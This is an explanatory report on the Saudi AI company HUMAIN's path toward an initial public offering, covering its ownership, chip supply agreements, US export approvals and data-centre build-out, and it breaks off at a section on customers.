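# HUMAIN's preparations for an initial public offering

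## What HUMAIN is and how a company goes public

On 5 September 2026, Tareq Amin, chief executive of the Saudi artificial intelligence company HUMAIN, announced that he was hiring a team to prepare the company for an initial public offering (IPO), which is a company's first sale of shares to the public. HUMAIN has not set a date or size for the sale.

The closest thing to a timetable is Amin's aim, stated in October 2025, to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, according to Semafor's *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (2026). That would be quick for such a young company. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) announced HUMAIN's launch on 12 May 2025 in *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), so the company was a week short of 16 months old when Amin began looking for his team. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) also counts 16 months, while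 Semafor's "barely two-year-old" overstates its age by about eight months. HUMAIN's age matters because people who buy shares want to see several years of accounts, and its first full calendar year of business ends only on 31 December 2026.

### Four lines of business

HUMAIN sells, or intends to sell, space in data centres, computing over the internet, AI models, and software that runs on those models. The industry calls a company that covers all these layers "full stack". On its website, HUMAIN presents this as convenient for customers, who can deal with one supplier instead of several. The four businesses have much less in common as investments, because a data centre requires a great deal of money before it earns anything, while HUMAIN released a chat app within four months of the company's launch.

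A data centre is a building full of computers, with the electricity supply and cooling to keep them running. HUMAIN wants other companies to run their models in its data centres. One example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors that Nvidia's partnership with xAI had brought HUMAIN the chance to host it (Fortune, 2025). The industry measures the size of a data centre in electrical power, usually in megawatts (millions of watts), because power limits how many chips a building can hold. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to official figures in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) gives HUMAIN's latest target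 as 3 gigawatts by 2030. That is more than six times the whole country's capacity in early 2026.

Cloud computing means renting processing power and storage over the internet. For example, a hospital group could rent HUMAIN's processors for a few weeks to train a model on its own scans, instead of buying its own. The company offers graphics processing units, the chips developers use to train most AI models, and language processing units, which run finished models fast. Its website describes the cloud business only in general terms and names no cloud product, so this is the hardest of HUMAIN's four businesses to judge from outside.

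HUMAIN's model business has a named product, ALLaM, which is older than the company. ALLaM is a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text how to write and answer questions, and it was built for Arabic first. The National Center for AI, under the Saudi Data and AI Authority, released the earlier versions. In August 2025, HUMAIN launched ALLaM 34B inside an app, HUMAIN Chat, which takes spoken Arabic in several dialects and switches between Arabic and English within a conversation (HUMAIN, 2025). The company advertised ALLaM 34B as the world's most advanced Arabic-first model, but the test result it cited supports only the narrower claim that the model led those "built in the Arab world" on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. That comparison leaves out the American and Chinese models that Arabic speakers can also use, and it is more than a year old.

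HUMAIN One is part of the applications business. An employee tells it what needs doing, by voice if they prefer, and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) do the work in the employer's other systems. HUMAIN is testing the product in its own operations, with more than 150 agents on jobs from payroll to project management, according to AI Magazine's *HUMAIN’s Bold Leap into Agentic AI* (2026). Descriptions of the product have changed somewhat. heise online's *Saudi Arabian Startup Launches AI Operating System* presented it as a voice-controlled alternative to Windows and macOS. By May 2026, HUMAIN (2026) was describing it as a system for businesses to build, run and supervise their own agents, with a workspace for programmers, a quality checker and a security monitor. HUMAIN planned to sell it worldwide through the online marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS),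 Amazon's cloud company.

### Who runs HUMAIN and who owns it

Amin, a Jordanian-American technologist, has been chief executive since the launch. He came from Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company that has owned 49% of HUMAIN since November 2026. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs HUMAIN, according to PIF's launch announcement and the Milken Institute's biography of Amin, and PIF and Aramco mentioned no change when they completed the share purchase. The Crown Prince is also prime minister and chairman of PIF, which holds the other 51%, so outside shareholders would want to know how HUMAIN settles conflicts between the interests of the company, its majority owner and the government.

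PIF is a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state. Saudi Arabia founded it in 1971, and for most of its history it did little more than look after the government's holdings in listed companies. It managed $150 billion in 2015 and manages more than $900 billion now. PIF (2026) reported that revenue grew 9% in 2025, to $120 billion, and net profit more than doubled, to $17 billion.

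Its investment return looks weaker. In those results, published in August 2026, PIF put its average annual return since 2017 at 5.8%. In April, when it announced its strategy for 2026 to 2030, PIF (2026) had given a figure of over 7%. The April figure probably covered only the years through 2024, as some of the other figures in that announcement did. If so, 2025 must have been a poor year to lower a long-term average that much. Return can differ from profit because it also counts changes in the value of what the fund owns, and PIF acknowledged that some of its assets had lost value.

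Unlike most investment funds, PIF starts companies as well as buying into existing ones. By its own count, it had created 103 between 2017 and the launch of HUMAIN. The government wants the economy to depend less on oil, an aim it calls Vision 2030, but private investors may hesitate to put the first billions into an industry the country barely has. PIF can fund a company through its early years. In return, it hopes for jobs, technology from foreign partners and businesses that others will later want to invest in. In AI, the country is betting on its energy in particular. *HumAIn* (2026), an entry in a policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes a national strategy that relies on abundant oil, growing renewables and cheap computing infrastructure.

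PIF has started 103 companies, and they all need money. Its new strategy includes helping some of its companies attract outside capital, and Semafor reported that the fund has been pressing those it created to rely less on the state. Selling shares to the public is one way to do that, and PIF is familiar with the process. PIF (2026) lists among its holdings the power developer ACWA Power and the digital services firm Elm, both of which trade in Riyadh. PIF also holds a stake in Saudi Tadawul Group, which operates the Riyadh exchange.

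### How an IPO works

An initial public offering (IPO) lets anyone with a brokerage account buy shares in a company that previously had only a few owners and whose shares outsiders couldn't easily buy. Going public commonly takes a year or more.

A company preparing to go public first has outside auditors check its past figures and fixes any problems they find. It also develops what bankers call an equity story, which uses forecasts to argue that the shares will be worth more later. HUMAIN is hiring for this stage.

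The company then chooses investment banks, which advise on timing and price and sound out large investors. In many offerings the banks also underwrite the sale, committing to buy the shares themselves and resell them, so the company gets its money even if demand is weak. A big offering takes several banks. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley, for instance, jointly led Innio's US IPO, according to Zawya's *ADIA, Advent-backed gas engine maker Innio raises $2.43bln in US IPO*.

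The company then files a draft of its offering document with the regulator, which is the Capital Market Authority (CMA) in Saudi Arabia and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the United States. Officials send back questions, and the company revises the draft until they have no more. They check whether the company has disclosed what a buyer needs to know, and their approval doesn't mean the shares are a good investment. American rules let a company begin this process confidentially. OpenAI filed confidentially in 2026, the week after Anthropic's own filing, according to Zawya's *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports*. The stock exchange must also admit the shares under its own rules.

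The finished document, called the prospectus, contains the audited accounts, the names of the main owners, the contracts on which the business depends, the risks, and what the company will do with the money. Because investors can sue over false statements in it, a prospectus is far better evidence than the press releases and conference remarks that the public has mostly had for HUMAIN.

To find a price, the banks usually announce a range, such as $9 to $11 a share, while the company's managers visit large investors to pitch the shares. Each investor says how many shares it would buy and at what price. The banks collect these orders in a "book", then agree with the company on a price at which orders exceed the shares on offer. Once the shares start trading on the exchange, buyers and sellers set the price. If a share sold at $10 ends its first day at $13, the extra $3 goes to whoever bought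 it at $10, and the company still gets only $10, less the banks' fees.

Companies in high demand among investors can depart from this routine. The rocket company SpaceX and the AI company Anthropic both went public in 2026, and Reuters' *Exclusive-Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) described bankers and lawyers complaining that they had never worked on anything like it.

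Amin's plan is more complicated because it calls for a dual listing, in which a company's shares trade on exchanges in two countries. A dual listing gives the company access to more investors, including funds that rarely or never buy in Riyadh, but the company must also follow a second regulator's rules for as long as its shares trade in the second country.

### New shares and existing shares

In an IPO, a company can issue new shares and receive the money buyers pay for them. Its existing owners can also sell shares they already hold, in which case the money goes to them, so an IPO can raise a large sum without the company receiving any of it.

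The table uses an invented company with 100 million shares, all owned by one fund, and an offering price of $10. It excludes fees.

| | The company sells 25 million new shares | The fund sells 20 million existing shares |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay | $250 million | $200 million |
| The money goes to | the company | the fund |
| Total shares afterwards | 125 million | 100 million |
| The public's part | 20% | 20% |
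| The fund's remaining shares, at $10 | $1 billion | $800 million |

The free float, the portion of a company's shares held by the public rather than by its controlling owners, is 20% either way. But only the sale of new shares gives the company $250 million to invest. Many real offerings include both new and existing shares.

HUMAIN has not announced whether it would sell new or existing shares. Its owners might find the choice difficult, because HUMAIN is in the middle of a building programme and needs the money new shares would raise, while PIF, which Semafor described as facing a cash squeeze, could use the proceeds from selling existing ones. The choice also affects control. With a 51% stake, PIF would fall just below half if HUMAIN issued new shares to outsiders equal to 2% of the enlarged company, and a 20% float made up only of new shares would reduce its stake to about 41%. If Aramco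 sold some of its existing shares instead, PIF would keep its 51%.

### Paying for data centres

HUMAIN needs so much money for capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on assets that last for years, here mostly data centres and chips. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, whose estimate Hancock cited, expects Saudi Arabia's expansion in AI and cloud computing to require up to $42 billion in project capital by 2030, even if developers complete only about half of the capacity they have announced. About $32 billion of that would be debt. An IPO could therefore supply only part of the money a builder like HUMAIN needs, and lenders' opinion of the company matters as much as shareholders'.

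Lenders want to see an offtake agreement, a customer's long-term contract to buy capacity. If a customer commits to paying for 100 megawatts over ten years, the developer can take that contract to a bank before the building exists, and the bank may accept the promised payments as security for a loan. The contract's value as security depends on whether the customer can pay and is legally bound to do so. Companies in this business often announce non-binding agreements, signed statements of intended terms that neither side yet has to carry out, which are of little use to a bank.

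Lenders prefer customers that are hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because they have the money to honour a ten-year commitment. Alvarez & Marsal observed that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres in new markets instead of building them, which benefits landlords. But hyperscalers can also compete with their partners. AWS, which is to carry HUMAIN One in its marketplace, is preparing to open its own cluster of data centres in Saudi Arabia.

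Kurt Davis Jr, who heads debt and capital advisory for the Middle East and Africa at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that a listing brings permanent capital, which unlike debt never has to be repaid, and audited figures that help lower the cost of borrowing. But he worried that a 2029 listing would come "mid-construction", with most of HUMAIN's capital spending still ahead. Investors would be valuing the company largely on unfinished buildings and the contracts it had signed to fill them.

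## May to November 2025: the launch, the chip agreements and the first listing target

HUMAIN's data centres could not earn revenue without chips, and in its first six months the company announced agreements with four American chipmakers. It needed the US government's permission to import most of those chips. On 19 November 2025 the government gave permission for a small part of what HUMAIN had planned. Three weeks earlier, before HUMAIN knew whether it would get permission, Amin had told reporters that the company must list its shares within three to four years.

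### The launch in May

HUMAIN launched on 12 May 2025, a day before US President Donald Trump's state visit to Riyadh, and PIF's publicists made use of the timing. In the email *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, OMalia (2025) of FTI Consulting, which represented PIF, offered the news to a contact who was preparing for the visit. The email is public because US law requires agents of foreign governments to file such material.

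PIF gave HUMAIN the job of streamlining "various data center initiatives" that others had begun, and of buying hardware for them. This helps explain how the company could announce projects of hundreds of megawatts on 13 May, a day after its launch. Trump and the chief executives of several American technology companies were in Riyadh that day for the Saudi-US Investment Forum.

### Four chip suppliers

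Nvidia was to supply the most chips. Nvidia (2025) announced that HUMAIN would build data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years and fill them with "several hundred thousand" Nvidia processors, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. The GB300, part of the Blackwell generation, was Nvidia's most advanced product that year. Nvidia gave no price and did not mention a purchase contract.

AMD (2025), Nvidia's main rival in these processors, did name a sum, saying that it and HUMAIN would invest up to $10 billion to install 500 megawatts over five years. It did not explain how the two would split the investment. The split matters because whatever HUMAIN spends on AMD's chips is revenue for AMD, while any money AMD puts in would reduce HUMAIN's bill.

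The AMD plan changed within months. In May, the first 50 megawatts were due by the end of 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD*. In November, AMD (2025) announced that it, HUMAIN and the network equipment maker Cisco planned a joint venture to install up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, with a first phase of 100 megawatts and operations beginning in 2026. The planned capacity had doubled, and the first installation had apparently slipped from 2025 to 2026. The joint venture had not yet been formed, although Middle East AI News had described the May agreement as a joint venture.

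Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, signed an effectively non-binding memorandum of understanding with HUMAIN in May "with the intent to enter a strategic collaboration" (Qualcomm, 2025). By October, HUMAIN was "targeting" 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 systems, starting in 2026, according to Qualcomm (2025), which again gave no price. The law firm Covington, which advised Qualcomm, called this a "transaction", so the companies probably negotiated a contract of some kind, though not necessarily an order for all 200 megawatts. HUMAIN was also the first customer for the new chips, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025), so it had no other buyer's experience to learn from.

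Groq makes the language processing units that HUMAIN rents out. It was the only one of the four with a substantial installation already operating in Saudi Arabia, the result of deals made before HUMAIN existed. In December 2024, Groq set up a computing cluster there in eight days under an agreement with Aramco Digital, the company Amin came from. In February 2025, the Saudi state committed $1.5 billion to expand Groq's service from a data centre in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, according to Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025). After HUMAIN's launch, Groq became an official provider of computing to the new company but announced no new money or capacity, so the $1.5 billion was not a HUMAIN purchase.

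| Supplier | Capacity or chips | Stated value | Period | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 500 MW; several hundred thousand processors, the first 18,000 of them GB300s | None | Five years from May 2025 | Not stated |
| AMD | 500 MW; no chip count | Up to $10 billion from the two companies together | Five years from May 2025 | Announced as an agreement; terms not public |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW | None | From 2026, no end date | Memorandum of intent in May; a target in October |
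| Groq | None | $1.5 billion, from the Saudi state | Money due during 2025 | Announced as a commitment; terms not public |

The first three rows add up to 1,200 megawatts, more than two and a half times the capacity of all Saudi Arabia's data centres in early 2026. But "up to" sets a maximum and no minimum, so HUMAIN could buy a tenth of these chips without contradicting the announcements. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would then owe a supplier anything. A prospectus would normally have to disclose any such obligation.

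### Why Washington had the last word

An American company that wants to ship a controlled chip abroad applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, for an export licence. BIS can refuse, or approve the sale with conditions, such as rules on how the buyer must guard the chips and who may use them.

Saudi Arabia has needed such licences since BIS extended the rules in October 2023. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists it among many affected countries, including Kuwait and Qatar. The most advanced data-centre chips need a regular licence, while some weaker ones can qualify for a lighter procedure, according to the *BIS 2023 Update Explainer* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The GB300 needs a regular licence.

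According to AFP's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales* (2025), the US government's main fear was that China would get the chips or the use of them. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025) gave specific grounds for concern. Saudi Arabia had agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and some Saudi companies spoke openly about using Chinese AI models. One of those companies was Aramco, which agreed in October 2025 to become a minority shareholder in HUMAIN. HUMAIN publicly promised not to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

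On 13 May, the day of the Nvidia and AMD announcements, BIS began withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of additional export controls that the Biden administration had issued in January and that would have taken effect on 15 May. The news made the obstacle look smaller than it was, because the 2023 licence requirement was separate and stayed in place. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS also intended to write a replacement but had not announced its date or content. HUMAIN was therefore planning five years of construction without knowing what export rules would apply in the second year.

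Groq was in the easiest position of the four suppliers because, according to Digital Watch's *AI chip firm Groq lands $1.5 billion Saudi investment*, it already had the licences it needed for its Saudi shipments. AMD listed export rules and licensing among the risks to its HUMAIN agreement when it announced the deal.

By August, HUMAIN had begun building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam, each with an initial capacity of up to 100 megawatts, and expected to open both in the second quarter of 2026. Amin told Bloomberg that HUMAIN had "local regulatory approval" for Nvidia's chips, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025). This presumably meant Saudi approval, which could not replace an American licence. At the end of October, Semafor noted that the Trump administration had still not publicly approved the chip exports.

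The New York Times reported that uncertainty about Saudi access to chips had also held up HUMAIN's agreement with a customer, xAI, according to Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*. A licence matters to shareholders because without one, HUMAIN could have a building with power and cooling, and a customer willing to rent it, but no Nvidia chips to put inside.

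### "This company must be listed"

On 28 October 2025, Amin spoke to reporters in Riyadh at the Future Investment Initiative, Saudi Arabia's main annual investment conference. He said he had no doubt that in three to four years "this company must be listed", and added, "I hope that it gets listed here and in Nasdaq as well."

Counting from that day, the window runs from October 2028 to October 2029. HUMAIN would have two full calendar years of results to show at the start of the window, 2026 and 2027, and a third, 2028, by the end.

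Amin said HUMAIN "must" list but only hoped to do so on two exchanges. Most headlines left out this distinction and reported a plan for a dual listing. Semafor more carefully wrote that HUMAIN would consider selling shares in both countries. The Jerusalem Post quotes Amin as saying the company "will be listed", while Semafor quotes him as saying it "needs to be listed". He may have made the point more than once that day, and the timetable is the same in each version.

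The reports conflict more seriously over which American exchange he meant. Maccioni's Reuters article, *Saudi AI firm Humain eyes dual listing on Saudi, NASDAQ exchanges* (2025), named Nasdaq, the New York exchange where many technology companies trade. So did *Humain CEO Targets Dual IPO Within Three to Four Years* in the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, whose reporter had asked Amin a question at the conference. But Argaam, a financial news site, named Nasdaq's older rival, the New York Stock Exchange, in *HUMAIN aims for dual listing on Tadawul, NYSE in 3-4 years* (2025), as did Arab News in *Saudi AI firm Humain targets dual listing on Tadawul, NYSE* (2025).

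Nasdaq is almost certainly right. Reuters quoted Amin directly as saying Nasdaq, whereas Argaam and Arab News only paraphrased him. Argaam also cited Asharq Al-Awsat as its source for the remarks, and Asharq Al-Awsat reported Nasdaq. Arab News credited its photograph to Argaam, so those two reports may not be independent.

Neither outlet appears to have published a correction. When the plan was in the news again in September 2026, Sharikat Mubasher's *PIF-backed HUMAIN ramps up IPO preparations with new team* gave the earlier target as Nasdaq, while Semafor wrote "New York", which fits either exchange. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) mentioned only a global market alongside the Saudi one. HUMAIN has not announced which exchange it will choose, and a hope expressed to reporters does not commit it to Nasdaq.

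### What HUMAIN could show investors

HUMAIN was less than six months old when Amin set the target, so it had no annual accounts. He instead offered mostly early evidence of use, along with some rules for spending money.

Amin said HUMAIN Chat had 300,000 active users in Saudi Arabia and that HUMAIN intended to take it to five more markets by December. For an app launched in August, 300,000 users was a respectable start, though it amounts to less than 1% of the country's roughly 35 million people. The figure is hard to interpret because Arab News did not report whether "active" meant opening the app every day or once that month, or whether any of the users paid.

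HUMAIN One, the agent software, was supposedly much further along. HUMAIN launched a version for automating back-office work at the same conference, together with a computer built to run it. Amin told the conference that the software was already in use across all Saudi government agencies and on trial at three organisations affiliated with PIF, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Other outlets were less precise. Issa, for instance, wrote in *AI firm Humain targets dual IPO in Saudi Arabia and US* of use "across Saudi government entities", without the "all". Asharq Al-Awsat also described the service as "available" to government bodies, which is a weaker claim because a ministry could have access to the software without using it.

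Even the stronger version would be weak evidence of demand, because HUMAIN and its first customers had the same owner, the Saudi state, and Amin gave no contract values or numbers of users. Government orders are real revenue if the government pays a normal price, and many technology companies started with them, but an investor in New York would want to see customers who were free to choose a competitor.

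Amin described two safeguards against building data centres that would stand empty. He said HUMAIN began construction only after customers had booked a facility, and its board approved a project only if the forecast showed a minimum internal rate of return, the yearly return at which a project's future income just repays its cost. He didn't disclose the minimum, and outsiders could not check the bookings. Construction in Riyadh and Dammam was under way by August, but HUMAIN did not announce its agreement with xAI until November.

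Amin promoted Saudi Arabia's land, energy and good connections to other countries. Saudi Arabia believed it could run AI software for 30% less than in the United States, Kahn reported. HUMAIN hoped this would make the country the third-largest provider of AI computing, after the United States and China, with 6 gigawatts by 2034. Such a saving would give foreign companies a strong reason to send work to Riyadh, but it was the seller's own forecast, and HUMAIN had not yet opened either of the data centres where it could be tested.

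Amin's remarks about money seem to conflict. "We have sufficient funding to support all our operational and expansion needs," he said, according to Arab News. But he also said that HUMAIN would not pay for its data centres alone and that an infrastructure fund, with a large conglomerate taking part, would help, according to Scaria's *In three to four years, this company needs to be listed*. He said one of HUMAIN's chip suppliers was also considering an investment, but did not name it. The same week, HUMAIN announced a data-centre partnership with AirTrunk, a developer backed by the investment firm Blackstone. Most likely, PIF's money covered the company's running costs and early projects, and Amin was already counting on partners for the rest when he called the funding sufficient. In that case, a listing was the slowest of several ways to bring in outside money.

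### The November approval

On 19 November 2025, while Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised chip sales to HUMAIN and to G42, a state-backed AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) gave their estimated value as $1 billion, or about $29,000 a chip if that sum refers to one company's allowance. The US and Saudi governments also signed an AI partnership during the visit.

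The word "equivalent" means that the limit applies to computing power. HUMAIN could perhaps use part of its allowance on chips from AMD or another American maker, which would leave less for Nvidia chips. The department did not publish a conversion method.

G42 and HUMAIN had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor them continuously. The specific conditions are secret. In *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, Hawkins cites people familiar with the matter who said the wider agreements between the governments included terms to stop technology reaching hostile countries, but who would not describe the conditions on the chips. Future shareholders would need to know what counts as a breach and whether BIS could then stop deliveries.

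The decision was still a breakthrough for HUMAIN. The US had previously resisted selling such chips directly to state-backed companies in the Gulf. Even in the UAE, where access was easier, earlier approvals had gone to American companies such as Microsoft. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sale as a precedent for how the US would deal with other countries over AI. A precedent helps HUMAIN, which will need further approvals. The Commerce Department said it would keep supporting exports of American AI technology to Saudi Arabia.

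The 35,000 chips would cover the first 18,000 that Nvidia announced in May and leave 17,000 over. Nvidia's May plan called for "several hundred thousand" processors in 500 megawatts. If that meant about 300,000, then 35,000 would need roughly 60 megawatts, less than a third of the planned initial capacity in Riyadh and Dammam.

On the day of the approval, HUMAIN (2025) announced a much larger plan to install up to 600,000 Nvidia processors within three years, in Saudi Arabia and, for the first time, the United States. The export allowance equals about 6% of that total. It would cover a larger share of the chips that need an export licence, since those that stay in the United States don't need one, but HUMAIN did not say how many would go to each country.

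Part of the total may also belong to a plan with AWS. The two companies had announced in May that they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in Saudi Arabia, and in November they said AWS would install and manage up to 150,000 chips in a Riyadh "AI Zone". HUMAIN described all 150,000 as Nvidia processors, but Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) includes Trainium, a chip Amazon designs itself, in the same number. The full 150,000 would be more than four times the number HUMAIN had permission to buy. AWS might obtain its own licences, as Microsoft had done in the UAE, but neither company said whose permission the AI Zone would rely on.

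## December 2025 to October 2026: data centres, customers and expected revenue

When HUMAIN got permission to import Nvidia's chips in November 2025, its data centres in Riyadh and Dammam were still under construction. By October 2026 it was selling computing on Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm chips and had announced customers for about a gigawatt of capacity. It had far less than that running, probably a few tens of megawatts.

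### Chips first, buildings later

The first Nvidia shipment arrived in late December 2025, less than six weeks after the US approval, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). HUMAIN could use such chips before finishing its own buildings because it also rents space in other companies' data centres (colocation). In October 2025 the Saudi technology firm Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) won a 51.2 million riyal ($13.7 million) contract to house a cluster of HUMAIN's computers, as Argaam's *MIS wins SAR 51.2M project with HUMAIN* (2025) reported. HUMAIN awarded MIS a larger hosting contract in June 2026. Mubasher's *MIS, HUMAIN collaborate to boost Saudi tech sector* put its value at more than 30% of MIS's 2025 revenue, which is roughly $100 million or more.

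MIS is also building for HUMAIN. It is listed on the Saudi Exchange and must disclose large contracts, so its filings are better evidence of HUMAIN's construction than most of HUMAIN's own announcements. When MIS won the project to design and build an AI data centre in December 2025, it disclosed only that the project was worth more than 155% of its 2024 revenue. Arab News' *Saudi PIF-backed Humain awards AI data center project to MIS* (2025) put the value at nearly 1.88 billion riyals, based on that figure. The companies signed on 4 March 2026 for about that sum, or $501 million including tax, according to Ismail's *MIS signs SAR 1.88 bn deal with HUMAIN* (2026). Middle East AI News' *MIS signs $500M AI data centre contract with HUMAIN* reported that the contract was to last 12 months and that MIS expected it to help its results from the second quarter.

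In August 2026 the project grew from 50 megawatts to 250, and the contract grew to more than 8.76 billion riyals ($2.34 billion), according to *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom* (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026). The price per megawatt fell slightly, from about $10 million to $9.4 million. MIS's shares reached a record high on the news. The expansion carries some risk for HUMAIN because the contract is worth about seven times what MIS earned in 2025, and MIS has to deliver a building with five times the capacity it first agreed to.

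HUMAIN's biggest site is at Al Sa'ad, in the east of Riyadh, where it plans a 6-gigawatt campus on 24 square kilometres. Work there had barely begun by the spring of 2026. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* reports that HUMAIN put the site's infrastructure out to tender in May, on terms that bring in a contractor before the design is finished. The same month, the construction database MEED Projects listed progress at zero, with a contract award due in August 2026 and completion in November 2029, so any earlier activity at Al Sa'ad was probably site preparation.

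### What is running

HUMAIN made many of its 2026 announcements at LEAP, a technology conference held in Riyadh around the start of September. The most concrete were about chips already in use.

AMD (2026) announced on 31 August that a cluster of its MI355X processors was serving HUMAIN's customers. Amin said HUMAIN would deploy 13,000 AMD chips during 2026, according to Middle East AI News. Each chip draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, so the chips alone would need about 18 megawatts, and perhaps 26 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN had planned 100 megawatts for the first phase of their joint venture. AMD says the venture is still on track for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, and expects up to 250 megawatts of newer chips to start coming online in the second half of 2027.

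HUMAIN also launched a cloud service on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce, one of the first customers, uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. HUMAIN reported that customers were using more than 90% of the cluster, which Middle East AI News took to confirm that demand exceeds supply. Demand may exceed supply, but a small cluster is easy to fill, particularly when a state-owned company has a government ministry as a customer. The cluster's current size isn't public, but it was presumably smaller at launch than the roughly 35 megawatts HUMAIN plans to reach by mid-2027.

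The Qualcomm installation is smaller still. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* describes a first phase of 1,024 chips for a data centre meant to reach 200 megawatts in 2026. Even if each chip used a kilowatt, the first phase would use only about 1 megawatt. Adobe was the first customer, and TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) describes the work as captioning data for Adobe's AI in the region.

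These three total roughly 60 megawatts, including the AMD chips due by the end of 2026 and the Nvidia capacity due by mid-2027 but excluding the Groq cluster in Dammam, which predates HUMAIN. The data centres in Riyadh and Dammam were to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each. Techstrong.it reported that HUMAIN now expects the two sites to have a combined 250 megawatts by early 2027.

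| Stage in October 2026 | Project | Capacity | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | AMD cluster | About 26 MW once all 13,000 chips are in (estimate) | End of 2026 |
| Running | Nvidia Blackwell cloud | Current size not public; about 35 MW planned | Mid-2027 |
| Running or being installed | Qualcomm, first phase | About 1 MW at most (estimate) | None given |
| Being built | Riyadh and Dammam | 250 MW together | Early 2027 |
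| Being built | MIS project | 250 MW | Original 50 MW due about March 2027 |
| Being built | HUMAIN's part of Oxagon | 100 MW | 2028 |
| Planned | Further Nvidia systems | Up to 84 MW | From late 2026 |
| Planned | Next AMD and Cisco phase | Up to 250 MW | From late 2027 |
| Planned | Centre with Together AI | 250 MW | 2027 |
| Planned | Al Sa'ad | 6,000 MW | Target dates conflict |

The figures in the second-to-last column should not be added together, because some may cover the same capacity. HUMAIN and its partners have given a figure of 250 megawatts for four items: the MIS contract, the Riyadh and Dammam sites, the next AMD phase and the Together AI centre. MIS may be putting up the building that will house Together AI's chips, and some of those chips could be AMD's. HUMAIN has a gigawatt of capacity on the way only if all four are separate. A prospectus would have to state how many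 separate projects there are, because investors need to know that to value the company.

### Targets that moved upwards

HUMAIN raised its 2030 target while its first sites were running late. At the start of September 2026, it was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, and it told Bloomberg that this timeline was on track, according to Hancock. By the time Aramco completed its purchase in November, the 2030 target had risen to 3 gigawatts.

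Martin (2026) had interviewed Amin in between for *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. Amin said that HUMAIN was not increasing its building plans at that point, but that he would "absolutely accelerate" if the Crown Prince asked him to. Whether the Crown Prince has asked is not public. Still, outside shareholders would be right to wonder whether HUMAIN bases its targets on customer orders or on the wishes of the Crown Prince, who is its chairman.

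If HUMAIN has 250 megawatts in early 2027, it must add about 700 more in each of the next four years to reach three gigawatts. All of Saudi Arabia added only about 400 megawatts between 2021 and early 2026. Electricity may not be the obstacle, since Martin says the Ministry of Energy has committed 16 gigawatts to HUMAIN. MEED Projects gives a completion date of November 2029 for Al Sa'ad, which doesn't fit either target because the campus alone would give HUMAIN 6 gigawatts before 2030. The date probably refers to a first phase or is outdated.

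Chips are a harder constraint. In October 2026 HUMAIN announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The first are to be installed before the end of the year. The expansion alone would use more than three-quarters of the 35,000-chip allowance from November 2025. Amin told Martin that the agreement between the US and Saudi governments gives HUMAIN access to all the chips it needs, and that he saw no obstacles. But the governments have not published the details, and Hancock noted in September that Saudi Arabia lacked the export status that, until 2027, lets G42 in the UAE buy advanced chips without a licence.

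### Who has agreed to use the data centres

HUMAIN has announced many customers, and their commitments vary from a purchase of a whole cluster to a promise to think about it.

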